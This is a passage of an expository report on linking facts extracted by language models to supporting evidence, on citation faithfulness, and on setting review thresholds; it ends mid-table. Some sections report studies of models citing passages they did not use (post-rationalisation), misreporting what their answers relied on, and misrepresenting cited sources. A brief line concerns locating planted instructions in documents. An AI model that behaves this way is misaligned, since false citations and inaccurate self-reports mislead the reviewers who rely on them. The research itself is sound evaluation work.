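Many questions about long documents require several pieces of evidence. In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs. Each question needed 2.57 pieces of evidence on average, often on different pages. To find the essential pieces, they hid one at a time from a strong model and kept a piece if the model could no longer answer correctly without it. This method misses evidence that appears twice. If two pages both give the number of participants randomised, the model can still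 answer when either page is hidden, so neither is kept, although either would make a good link.

The evidence for a single number may need to include more than the cell it appears in. *AttriSwarm* (2026) instructs models that mark evidence on slides to include the whole table or chart, with its headers, axes and legend, and to draw several boxes if the evidence is in separate places. A box around only "388" would be more precise, but without the column header a reviewer couldn't tell whether it was the number of people randomised or screened.

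When a document doesn't contain a fact, there may be nothing to link to. On the scanned forms that people checked for Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 84% of the fields got a box, and most of the other fields were blank. On a form, a link could still lead to the empty space beside the field's label. In ordinary text, the best evidence for an absence is a record of where someone looked. Codex gave no quotation for two of the 102 articles because it didn't find the term "Spanish plume" in the body of either one. The term does occur among one article's references, so "no mention" is correct for that article only if references don't count.

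The reliability of a claim that something is absent from the literature also depends on how much of the literature was searched. When Al Kalbani and colleagues asked five tools to find the 102 articles themselves, no tool found more than 42, and 45 articles did not appear by name in any tool's results. Logging in to a university library raised Codex's total from 42 to 82 and Claude Code's from 15 to 79. A tool that reported "no article describes this" after the first search would have based that conclusion on less than half of the articles. For the syntheses, the researchers required the wording "Not established by the provided sources", which limits the claim to the documents supplied.

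When sources conflict, a fact needs more than one link. In the example described earlier, the lease supports an end date of 2014, but the registration certificate supports 2013. A reviewer who sees only one of the two passages has no reason to doubt it. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked for a table listing contradicting sources beside supporting ones and told the tools not to claim a consensus that the articles did not demonstrate. One synthesis still claimed "absolute consensus". Another described the plume as warm and moist, as several of the articles do, although the original 1968 description was of warm, dry air above a moist layer. A link to one of those later articles would meet the first four conditions but not the fifth.

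### Ways of making a link

There are four common ways to attach a passage to a fact, and they fail differently.

| Method | Typical failure |
|---|---|
| The model writes a quotation, and a program finds it in the text | The words are real but don't support the fact, or a small copying error prevents a match |
| The link stores the positions of the first and last characters | The positions shift when the text changes |
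| The model writes the coordinates of a box on the page image | The box is on the right page but in the wrong place |
| A program searches for a passage after the model has answered | The search finds a passage that resembles the answer, even if the answer is wrong |

Character positions are the most exact. In the trial sentence, 412 occupies characters 1 to 3 and 388 occupies characters 30 to 32. Models process text in tokens and are bad at counting thousands of characters, so having a program calculate the positions from a quotation is safer. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* uses a database function that returns the position where a quotation starts, or 0 if the quotation isn't there. The positions hold only for one version of the text. If new PDF software adds a single space near the start of a document, every later link is off by one.

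Boxes work on scans, tables and charts, but many models draw them badly. Ma and colleagues gave credit only when a model had both the right answer and adequate evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 76.0 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than Gemini on answers alone (87.1 against 86.1), but only 59.0 when evidence counted too. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 85.9 on answers alone and 17.5 with evidence. *DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on a similar task. Without special training, even models with more than 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) rarely found the right part of the page more than 35% of the time. Training on examples with marked evidence raised the scores of much smaller models by over 20 points.

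The main difficulty seems to be writing coordinates. In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) gave six open-weight models the same questions and pages, and asked them to identify the evidence once with coordinates and once with quotations. Separate software divided the pages into paragraphs, tables and figures and matched each quotation to one of these. A box counted as right if its overlap with the correct box was at least half of the total area the two covered. The models found at most 8.1% of the necessary evidence with coordinates and between 25.9% and 46.9% with quotations, while the quality of their answers changed little. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 68.9% with coordinates in Ma and colleagues' tests on single documents, so closed models can learn the format.

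Part of the improvement came from the extra software. When Liu and colleagues moved each badly drawn box to the nearest paragraph, table or figure on the page the model had named, the models still found only 5.0% to 23.5% of the evidence. Searching with only the question and the model's answer found 32.5% to 42.8%, which was more than the quotations found for three of the six models. A passage found this way may help a reviewer, but it doesn't show whether the model used it.

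The software always matches a quotation to some part of the document, so even an invented quotation gets a link to real text. If a model wrote "400 people were randomised", the software would probably link it to the sentence containing 388. That link would help a reviewer who opened it, but a system that only counted links would treat the false fact as supported. The method also can't quote a chart that has no caption or note. Liu and colleagues trained one model to quote better evidence, which raised the share of evidence it found from 39.9% to 51.3%. However, the model then cited 4.6 passages per answer instead of 2.1, which gives a reviewer more to read, and the advantage disappeared when they limited it to the original number.

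On simple forms, searching the text for the value may be enough to locate it. Harikrishnan and colleagues found that a text search located the right place for 69% of fields on the shareholding notices, compared with 59% for their trained vision model. But on the familiar invoices and business documents, the search located 57% of fields correctly and the trained model 85%.

Searching for evidence after the answer is written also works for longer text. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* retrieves the three paragraphs that share the most distinctive words with an answer and shows the shared words in bold. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared this general approach with having models cite as they write. Citing afterwards gave more statements a source, while citing during writing favoured precision.

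### The FullCite experiments

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, made a more detailed comparison with a system called FullCite. It requires every claim in an answer to carry the name of a document and a word-for-word quotation from it. They tried three ways of enforcing this:

- **Prompting** only asks the model to follow the format.
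- **Constrained decoding** blocks any token that would break the format or depart from the text of the chosen document. If the model gets stuck, it starts again, up to three times.
- **Matching afterwards** lets the model write freely, then replaces an inexact quotation with the most similar passage in the document it named.

They also tested a simpler baseline that writes the answer first and then searches for evidence. The questions came from ASQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and ExpertQA (32 specialist fields). The scores below are F1 out of 100 for finding the right passages.

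| Method | Model | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Qwen3-8B | 12.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Prompting | Gemma 3 12B | 12.4 | 28.8 | 16.0 |
| Constrained decoding | Qwen3-8B | 55.1 | 17.4 | 27.2 |
| Constrained decoding | Gemma 3 12B | 30.0 | 20.8 | 27.3 |
| Matching afterwards | Qwen3-8B | 61.9 | 24.2 | 28.4 |
| Matching afterwards | Gemma 3 12B | 41.8 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Answer first, then search | Gemma 3 12B | 75.1 | 16.8 | 32.7 |

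Matching afterwards did better than constrained decoding in every comparison, though sometimes by a small margin. One of the paper's examples shows why. A document says that "culturally responsible" learning environments affirm students' value, but the model wrote "culturally responsive". Constrained decoding would have rejected the quotation at that word and started again, whereas matching afterwards found the intended sentence.

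The large gain on ASQA came partly from repairing quotations and partly from citing sources that Qwen had previously left out. Qwen's F1 for naming the right documents rose from 33.9 to 81.0. The stricter methods also led to many more refusals on ASQA, with 41.7% of questions refused under matching afterwards and 56.6% under constrained decoding, compared with 0.2% under prompting. A company extracting facts might accept this, because reviewers can at least see from a refusal where to look. On BioASQ, Gemma did better with prompting than with either stricter method, so enforcing a format doesn't always improve the evidence.

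The simple search did best on ASQA and ExpertQA and nearly worst on BioASQ. ASQA questions came with 1.6 documents on average, and BioASQ questions came with five. This may explain part of the difference, because a search has fewer wrong passages to choose from in a smaller collection. The models also had trouble with larger collections. With prompting, 81.8% of their citations on BioASQ were to the first two of the five documents.

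FullCite scores a model's quotation against the source by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the number in the two combined, and accepts scores of 0.7 or higher. If a model misquoted the trial sentence with 338 in place of 388, the two versions would share six of eight words and score 0.75. If it swapped the numbers and wrote "388 people were screened and 412 randomised", the score would be 1, because the measure ignores word order. FullCite would then show the reader the real sentence beside a claim based on the false one. Any system that repairs quotations should keep the model's original wording and flag changes to numbers.

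Both models are small and open-weight, and the coding agents in the 102-article test copied text far more reliably. The comparison of methods may still be useful to companies that run small models on their own computers, but inexact copying is now a minor problem for companies using the leading models.

### When the model chooses the source

Search assistants have to both find a source and represent it correctly. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from 28 online forums to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They downloaded the cited pages where they could and had GPT-4o-mini judge 761,495 citations. On samples of 200, its judgements agreed well with the majority view of three people (Cohen's kappa of 0.79 to 0.88).

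In 30.6% of the citations, the answer misrepresented the page or attributed something to it that wasn't there. Most of these were complete failures, and only a few lost a qualifier or reversed the direction of a claim. Separately, 27.1% of citations led to an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Depending on the model, 2.1% to 15.5% of citations led to pages that no longer existed, including a national climate assessment whose government website had closed.

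The models that represented their sources most faithfully tended to cite less suitable ones. Claude Haiku misrepresented 12.3% of its sources, and 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable. For GPT-5, the figures were 42.3% and 8.0%. Models from the same company had similar results, which suggests that the company's search system largely determines which sources a model uses. When asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's cited the US National Institutes of Health while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs.

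The 30.6% is probably too high for extraction, where the model is given the whole document. Seo and colleagues compared each answer with their own downloaded copy of the page. If the page had changed, or the download had missed part of it, an accurate citation could look fabricated. They could retrieve only 58.3% of the web addresses. They argue that the missing pages, many of them forums, would have made the results worse. That is plausible for the results on source type but less obvious for those on faithfulness.

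Older figures are higher still. SourceCheckup (Wu and colleagues, 2025; first version titled *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, 2024) splits medical answers into statements and checks each against the cited sources. According to Al Kalbani and colleagues' summary, between 50% and 90% of the answers from seven models lacked full support. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. Companies have since replaced those models, so the figures are no guide to current error rates. They also can't be compared directly with the 30.6% in *Verified Misguidance*, which counts citations on many subjects instead of medical statements, so the similar numbers don't show that models have failed to improve.

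## Whether the model used the passage it cites

A passage can support a fact even if the model never used that passage to produce it. Suppose two models get a page that names Germany's capital and the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The first learned the answer in training, answers "Berlin" from memory, and then cites the page. The second knows nothing about Germany, reads the answer on the page, and cites it. The two outputs are identical and both links support the answer, but only the second model's link is faithful, meaning that it leads to the passage the model used.

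The example comes from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* by Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024). In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds passages and a model answers from them. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model received the cited document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. They call it "post-rationalization" when a model answers from memory and then finds a source to fit.

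Their definition makes support a part of faithfulness. Keeping the two separate is more useful, because a model can also use a passage but misread it, as probably happened with the 412 in the trial example.

| | The passage supports the fact | The passage doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| **The model used it** | 388, read in the trial sentence | 412, misread in the trial sentence |
| **The model didn't use it** | Berlin, recalled and linked to a page that states it | Berlin, recalled and linked to a page about the city's nightlife |

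A reader can't tell from the rows which facts the model took from the passages it cites. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adopts Wallat and colleagues' conditions for AI-written reports on companies' environmental and social records. Language models and human experts then score the reports. A judge with only a report and its sources can check that a source exists and supports a statement, but showing that the source caused the model to write the statement requires an experiment on the model.

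### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model trained to answer from supplied passages and cite them. They took a few cited words from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The added words don't support the answer, so a model that cites passages for their meaning should ignore them. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was chosen at random, and in 57% when it was a relevant passage that the original answer hadn't cited.

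Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted words. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the summary. This happened with 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 2.9% on a set of web pages. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better.

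The control matters most when the answer already cites the altered passage for something else. The model cited such passages every time without the planted claim and in 79% to 90% of cases with it, so the high rate only reflects how the test chose the passages. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the planted claim, the rate was 11% to 20%.

Even these lower rates are hard to interpret. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may be following its instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted words are in the passage. The test also shows only that the citation moved. The model may still have taken the answer from the Ledger article, so the rate doesn't measure how often answers come from memory.

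### Removing sentences

If a model used a sentence, removing it should make the answer less likely. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to score every sentence in a document. It deletes a random selection of sentences, about half on average, and records the probability that the model would still write the same answer. After repeating this, typically 32 times, it fits a formula in which the log-odds of the answer equal a constant plus a score for each sentence present. The fitting method sets most scores to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 rounds of deletion were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

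Deleting sentences at random works better for repeated evidence than removing one sentence at a time. Suppose one sentence in the trial report's abstract and another in its results both give the figure 388, and the model needs only one of them. Removing either sentence alone changes nothing, so both would seem irrelevant. With random deletion, the answer is likely whenever the abstract's sentence is kept, and in half the cases where it is deleted, because the results sentence is kept in half of those. Each sentence therefore gets about half the weight it would have if it were the only one.

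Memory causes a similar problem that random deletion can't solve. If a model that reads "Berlin" on the page would have answered "Berlin" without it, no sentence gets much weight. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect low weights to reveal answers that came from memory, but low weights show only that the model didn't need the page, and it may still have used it.

### Changing the facts

Changing a fact in the document can show whether a model answers from the document or from memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, gave six small open-weight models 800 general-knowledge questions, each with five passages. They then replaced a number in the model's answer, usually a date, with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, while one that gave the original number had relied on memory. When the passages dated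 the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B repeated that date. When they dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, it answered 1037 but still cited two of the passages.

The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Among five sizes of Qwen2.5, the share tended to rise with model size, reaching 13.3% for the largest. The four larger models in the test attached citations to 89–100% of their answers from memory, about the same rate as for their other answers.

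These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. The largest Qwen model answered from memory instead of the passage in 8.5% of cases when the false date was off by two to five years, and in 17.6% when it was off by more than a century. A model can be right to reject an absurd date, so the small changes give the fairer estimate. An earlier version of the test changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the true year. Correcting this reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

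In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model reported the false date but added that the source looked wrong, which is what an extractor should do.

Removal tests did poorly at finding the remembered answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite had an AUROC of 0.507, no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues found that software for judging whether a passage supports a statement also did no better than chance. They argue that this is unavoidable because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, but their results don't show that. They had removed the true value from every passage, so none of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 remembered answers cited a passage containing the value it gave, compared with 96.5% of its other cited answers. The software failed to detect that the dates in the answers and passages were different, though a plain text search would have separated the two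 groups almost perfectly.

Other evidence suggests that models seldom replace a document's facts with remembered ones. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 Wikipedia introductions and on copies with invented names, dates and numbers. On questions that the text answers directly, all nine did worse with the invented copies, by 1.9 to 9.3 percentage points, although three of the drops could be due to chance. But at most 1% of the wrong answers matched the real-world fact. This is only partly reassuring, because with every name changed, little is left to remind the model of the real fact. In tests that changed only some of the details, accuracy was lowest when about half were changed, so familiar names beside unfamiliar facts may be harder for models than complete fiction.

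### Asking the model

Asking a model what it relied on would be simpler, but in one test the answers were often wrong. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models prompts in which the user suggested an answer. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave the same answer in at most one of four attempts without it. Each model had to end its response by naming anything its answer depended on. Nine of the models named fewer than a third of the influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 named 55%, but it also named 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. The models' balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential suggestions they named and the share of other suggestions they correctly left out, ranged from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.66.

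Zhou and colleagues trained four small open-weight models on examples labelled by this removal test, which raised the models' balanced accuracy to between 0.85 and 0.90. The leading models had no such training. Their results concern suggestions rather than documents, but they are still a reason to doubt an extractor's own account of where it found a value.

### Looking inside the model

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examined the computation inside Llama-3.1-8B to see how the model determines whether to cite, whereas the experiments above changed a model's input and observed its output. The researchers ran each question twice, once with a document that answered it, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a sentence of the same form about something else. They instructed the model to add the marker "[1]" to information from the document, and to answer from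 memory without a marker if the document was irrelevant. After writing "Kampala", the model could either open a bracket to begin a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured the difference between the model's raw scores for these two tokens.

They then used activation patching to find which parts of the model control that choice. Patching copies some of the model's activations, the numbers computed in its layers, from one run into the other and measures how far the gap moves when the model finishes. Suppose the gap is +4 with the relevant document and −4 with the irrelevant one. If copying one set of activations from the relevant run into the irrelevant run moves the gap from −4 to −1, that set restores three eighths of the difference. Copying in the other direction shows which parts are necessary for the citation.

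The model's decision to cite depended heavily on matching names. Its earliest layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and later computation carries the result to "Uganda" in the question. The question is the same in both runs, but swapping the activations for its word "Uganda" between runs was enough to restore or remove the citation. The model seems to mark the name as one the document has already mentioned.

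Many components in the middle layers also contribute. Disrupting a single one could remove more than 60% of the preference for citing, but individual components typically restored only 10% to 30% of it. Several conditions apparently must hold before the model cites.

The activations for the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may produce citations in parallel with answers instead of deriving them from the answers. In support of this, making the components they had identified 20% stronger restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the answers.

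However, they didn't trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't say how much answering and citing overlap. They studied one small model from 2024, using one-sentence documents and questions about single facts. With only one document, the model chose whether to cite it, but not which passage to cite. When they strengthened the same components on questions that need several documents, the share of fully correct citations rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

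The paired documents also make name matching look worse than it is. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so a matching name was a good sign of relevance. A document stating that Uganda exports coffee would better test whether the model cites a document only because the name matches. The Heath Ledger case suggests that some models might do this.

### Whether it matters to a reviewer

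How a model found a supported fact doesn't seem to matter to a reviewer who opens the link. If the model recalls 388 as the number randomised and links to a sentence that gives the same number, the reviewer can see that the fact is correct without knowing how the model found it.

The usual reply is that if citing is a separate habit, it will fail unnoticed when the model's memory and the document disagree. In the earlier case, a trial report gives 388 but the model remembers 383 from another account. The model might return 383 and link to the sentence about randomisation because that sentence has the right names in it, and the link would look like any other. Token probabilities might not give a warning either. In five of Abbas and colleagues' six models, the probability of the disputed number, measured with the passages present, did not usefully indicate whether the number came from memory.

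But the cited passage also fails to support the value, so ordinary checks can catch the error. A reviewer who opens the link will see 388, and a program that searches the sentence for 383 won't find it. Documents that contain both the wrong number and the right one cause the most trouble. A model that had learned the outdated share value of 181,170 from an earlier filing could return that value and link to a page that does state it.

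A passage that supports the fact is therefore enough for a reviewer who reads each passage in context, or for an auditor who returns to a fact a year later. A developer trying to find out why an extractor keeps returning 412 needs the passage that caused the error, even though it doesn't support the fact. Someone looking for hidden instructions in a document also needs the passage that influenced the output. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, ContextCite ranked the planted instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time. A researcher who treats agreement between three papers as independent confirmation needs passages that support the fact and that the model used, because a model that recalled the same number each time would make the papers appear to agree.

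A company that accepts facts without review needs to know how often its extractor overrides the document. No current method reliably detects this for a single fact. At best, 45% of the answers that Abbas and colleagues' detector flagged as coming from memory actually did. The detector mostly measures whether the model can give the value without the passage, and models usually follow the passage even when they can. Qwen2.5-7B could give 220 of the values without passages, but it still followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases.

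The overall rate is easier to estimate. The company can change some values in a sample of documents by small, plausible amounts, along with every heading and total that repeats them, and count how often the extractor returns the original. This requires only the extractor's output, so it also works with commercial models. The test is most useful for published trials and listed companies, which may have appeared in the model's training data, and less useful for private invoices, which probably did not.

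## How a reviewer should set and use a threshold

A threshold divides extracted facts into those that a person checks and those that go into the record unread. If the scores are calibrated, the right threshold depends only on how much harm an error does, how much work a check takes and how often a check catches an error. Vendors suggest round numbers such as 0.90, which may not suit a particular review.

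### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be a fact's certainty score, *L* the cost of leaving an error in the record, *c* the cost of one check, and *r* the chance that a check fixes the error if there is one. The fact is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so a check saves (1 − *p*) × *r* × *L* on average. It is worth making when

(1 − *p*) × *r* × *L* > *c*,

which is the same as *p* < 1 − *c*/(*rL*). Suppose an error costs $50, a check costs $1 and a check fixes 80% of errors. Then *c*/(*rL*) is 1/40, or 0.025, and the threshold is 0.975.

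The table applies this to a batch of 10,000 facts with three different scores.

| Score | Facts | Expected errors | Cost of checking the group | Saving from checking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 7,000 | 35 | $7,000 | $1,400 |
| 0.95 | 2,000 | 100 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| 0.70 | 1,000 | 300 | $1,000 | $12,000 |

With no review, all 435 errors remain and cost $21,750. With the threshold, the reviewer spends $3,000 on 3,000 checks and fixes 320 of the 400 errors in the two lower groups. That leaves 115 errors, which cost $5,750, so the total is $8,750. Full review costs $10,000 and leaves 87 errors, which cost $4,350, so the total is $14,350. Full review leaves 28 fewer errors than the threshold but costs $5,600 more overall, because most of the review money is spent on facts that are almost certainly right.

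A reviewer can also use the same arithmetic to work out what error cost a suggested threshold assumes. For a company with these checking costs, Box's advice to accept values scored 0.90 or above is right if an error costs about $12.50. In the batch, where an error costs $50, a threshold of 0.90 would leave the middle group unread and raise the total cost to $10,750.

Of the three quantities, *r* is probably the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how often people notice errors. If a check fixed only half of the errors, the threshold would fall to 0.96, since a less reliable check is worth paying for only when the fact is more doubtful. Reviewers can also introduce errors into correct facts. If they did so in 0.5% of checks on correct facts, and each of these errors also cost $50, the original threshold would fall from 0.975 to about 0.969.

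The effort a check takes, *c*, also varies. Opening the document and finding the passage can be much of the work, so a good evidence link lowers *c*. Once the reviewer has opened a page to check a doubtful field, checking the neighbouring fields may take only a few seconds more.

### When the scores are too high

Suppose only 97% of the facts scored 0.995 are correct. The top group then contains 210 errors instead of 35. The reviewer still checks only the groups below the threshold, so 290 errors remain and the total cost is $17,500. Full review is now cheaper, at $16,100, but a company that trusted the miscalibrated scores would still choose the threshold.

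The usual summary statistics would barely show the problem. The top group's scores are too high by 0.025 and the others are accurate, so the ECE is only 0.0175, which looks excellent. The scores still rank the three groups correctly. But the decision depends on the top group's accuracy, which has fallen below the break-even point of 97.5%.

A reviewer therefore needs to test a threshold on the kind of documents it will be used for, looking at values with scores close to it. Harikrishnan and colleagues advise against reusing a threshold on a new kind of document, because values scored 0.90 or more were much less accurate on their shareholding notices than on familiar documents.

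### Coverage and error rate

Often nobody can quantify the harm an error would do. A reviewer can instead measure coverage and error rate at each threshold on a labelled sample and choose from the results. Coverage is the share of facts accepted without review, and the error rate is the share of those accepted facts that are wrong. If the scores in the batch are calibrated, a threshold of 0.975 gives 70% coverage and an error rate of 0.5%, while a threshold of 0.90 gives 90% coverage and an error rate of 1.5%.

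*Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts records from handwritten land registers for a government office in Bangladesh. A page's score is the lowest probability that the model gave to any token in any field, so one doubtful digit can lower it. Pages scoring at least 0.99 get a quick check, in which the reviewer compares the values with the scan and confirms them with one key. The rest get a full review, field by field. The table shows the results for about 5,100 index pages from 15 villages that the model had not seen in training.

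| Threshold | Pages passed to quick check | Passed pages with no errors | Wrong pages sent to full review | Villages where under 99% of passed pages are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 73.0% | 98.6% | 92.0% | 7 |
| 0.98 | 62.7% | 99.0% | 95.4% | 7 |
| 0.99 | 52.8% | 99.3% | 97.2% | 5 |
| 0.995 | 40.5% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 3 |
| 0.999 | 12.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1 |

These scores aren't calibrated probabilities, but they don't need to be, because the office can read the accuracy at each threshold from the table. At 0.99, 19 of the 2,702 passed pages were wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.999 would catch about 18 of those errors but send some 2,050 more pages to full review, which is more than 100 pages for each error caught. That might be worthwhile for land ownership, but clearly not for a library catalogue.

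Recalibration can't improve this trade-off because, as Abbasli and colleagues note, it leaves the facts in the same order. Improving it requires a score that ranks the facts better. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues at the Singapore bank OCBC measured how much a better ranking helps. They combined image quality, the value's position on the page, content rules and agreement between two models into one score. The table shows how many fields a company could accept without exceeding a given error rate.

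| Documents | Error rate up to 5% | Error rate up to 10% | Error rate up to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 28.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% |
| Synthetic invoices | 68.4% | 72.3% | 81.6% |
| Advertising order forms | 41.3% | 70.8% | 83.8% |

With the models' own stated confidence, coverage at the 10% limit was never more than 7%. The improvement is large, but a bank would be unlikely to accept invoices with one wrong field in 20, and even with that error rate allowed, a person would have to check 72% of the fields on real invoices. This is partly because the extractors got only 52% to 64% of fields right before any selection.

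A target for the average error rate can also lead a reviewer to skip checks that would save more than they cost. At a threshold of 0.90, the accepted facts in the batch have an average error rate of 1.5%, below the break-even rate of 2.5%. But they include 2,000 facts with an error rate of 5%, and each dollar spent checking those would save two. The cost rule avoids this problem because it is based on each fact's own chance of error, not on an average in which very safe facts offset doubtful ones.

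### Different thresholds for different fields

Errors in some fields of a document can cost far more than errors in others. If a check costs $1 and fixes 80% of errors, the threshold is 0.75 for a tag whose error costs $5, 0.975 for an amount whose error costs $50, and 0.99975 for a bank account number whose error costs $5,000. A labelled sample of ordinary size can't show that a score is accurate to four decimal places, so it makes sense to check every account number. A field whose error costs less than $1.25 is never worth checking.

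The same score may also mean different things in different fields, as with the dates and amounts discussed earlier. Separate thresholds can correct for this, but each one needs its own labelled examples. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, tested the idea on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 shop receipts, of which only 49% were correct. Gurram divided the fields into three groups by how clearly each value matched a place in the document. For example, a bare "2" that appears in eight places counts as weakly supported.

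With a simple score and a target error rate of 10%, separate thresholds for the three groups raised coverage from 12.8% to 21.2%. With a better score, already trained on the same information, separate thresholds lowered coverage from 31.8% to 30.7% and raised the error rate slightly above the target. The grouping also gave no clear benefit when other models extracted data from the same receipts. Including information about the field in the score is therefore better where possible. Separate thresholds are useful mainly when the score can't be changed, as with a vendor's product, or when errors have more serious consequences in some groups than in others.

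Rare fields may have too few examples for their own threshold. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which deals with the requests AI agents send to other software, sets a threshold and an error limit for each role a field can play. Roles that the method can't certify individually share one threshold.

A reviewer can also use two thresholds to decide which facts get a quick check and which get a full one. Suppose a quick check costs 20 cents and fixes half of the errors, while a full check costs $1 and fixes 80%. If each error costs $50, the quick check is worthwhile for scores below 0.992. The full check fixes another 30% of errors, which is worth the extra 80 cents only for scores below about 0.947. Munim and colleagues' timing study suggests how much the cost of the two checks can differ. On complete ownership records, four operators worked 4.7 times faster than by typing with a quick check,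 and 1.9 times faster with a full review.

### A fixed number of checks

Many teams have a fixed number of hours rather than a price per check. If all errors cost the same and are equally easy to find and fix, the team should start with the lowest score and continue until time runs out, so only the ranking of the scores matters. With time for 1,500 checks in the batch, the reviewer would check all 1,000 facts scored 0.70 and 500 of those scored 0.95. The next check would still cost $1 and save $2, which is a good argument for more hours.

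When costs differ, the team should rank facts by (1 − *p*) × *r* × *L*/*c*, the expected saving per dollar or minute of checking. An amount scored 0.95 with $50 at stake comes before a tag scored 0.70 with $5 at stake, because the expected losses are $2.50 and $1.50. The numerical values of the scores matter again because they are multiplied by costs. Choosing the best set of checks of different lengths is a knapsack problem, like filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable items. Ranking gives only an approximate solution, but with thousands of short checks it loses at most about the value of one check.

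Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested this kind of ranking on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong. They multiplied each answer's risk by estimates of how easily the evidence would allow a correction and how serious the error would be. The reviewer had time to check 144 answers. Almost all the answers selected by risk alone were wrong, so the new ranking hardly changed the number of errors caught. But it raised the number that the available evidence could definitely correct from about 43 to 102.

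The result is less impressive than it sounds because Park and colleagues assigned both the ease of correction and the final credit for a repair largely by type of error. The ranking therefore favoured the types that could earn credit, and it left more serious errors in place. Altered numbers are easy to correct, while overstated conclusions are harder to correct and often do more damage. The test gave no credit for deletion, although a reviewer can still delete a false conclusion they can't correct.

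### When the likeliest error isn't the best one to review

A reviewer may correct one error in a fact and still leave the fact wrong. This happens most easily in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities such as people, companies and places. If the extractor has confused two people with the same name, correcting the mix-up once can repair every fact about them. But a fact may also have the wrong relation, such as "employed by" instead of "founded", which correcting the person's identity won't repair.

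*When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two facts. The first has a 60% chance that both its entity and its relation are wrong, and is otherwise correct. The second has a 40% chance that only its entity is wrong. If a reviewer has time to check one entity, checking the second fact's entity repairs 0.4 errors on average. Checking the first fact's entity repairs nothing, even though it is more likely to be wrong, because the relation is wrong whenever the entity is. In the cost rule, *r* is 0 for the first fact's check and 1 for the second's.

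Lin and colleagues then simulated audits of graphs that Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-4.1 had extracted from two sets of 500 documents. They fixed the analysis before scoring either set. The reviewer could spend 20% of what it would cost to check every fact, and could check whole facts or shared entities. Four plans decided what to check:

- **Facts only** checks the facts most likely to be wrong and ignores shared entities.
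- **Error times reach** values an entity check by the chance that the entity is wrong, multiplied by the number of facts that use it.
- **Separate estimates** counts a repair only if everything else in the fact is right, and multiplies separate probabilities to find the chance of that.
- **Joint estimates** also counts only complete repairs, but uses a model that predicts combinations of errors directly.

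The table shows how many wrong facts remained after each audit.

| Plan | Qwen, test set | GPT-4.1, test set | Qwen, second set | GPT-4.1, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 4,057 | 4,908 | 4,453 | 4,987 |
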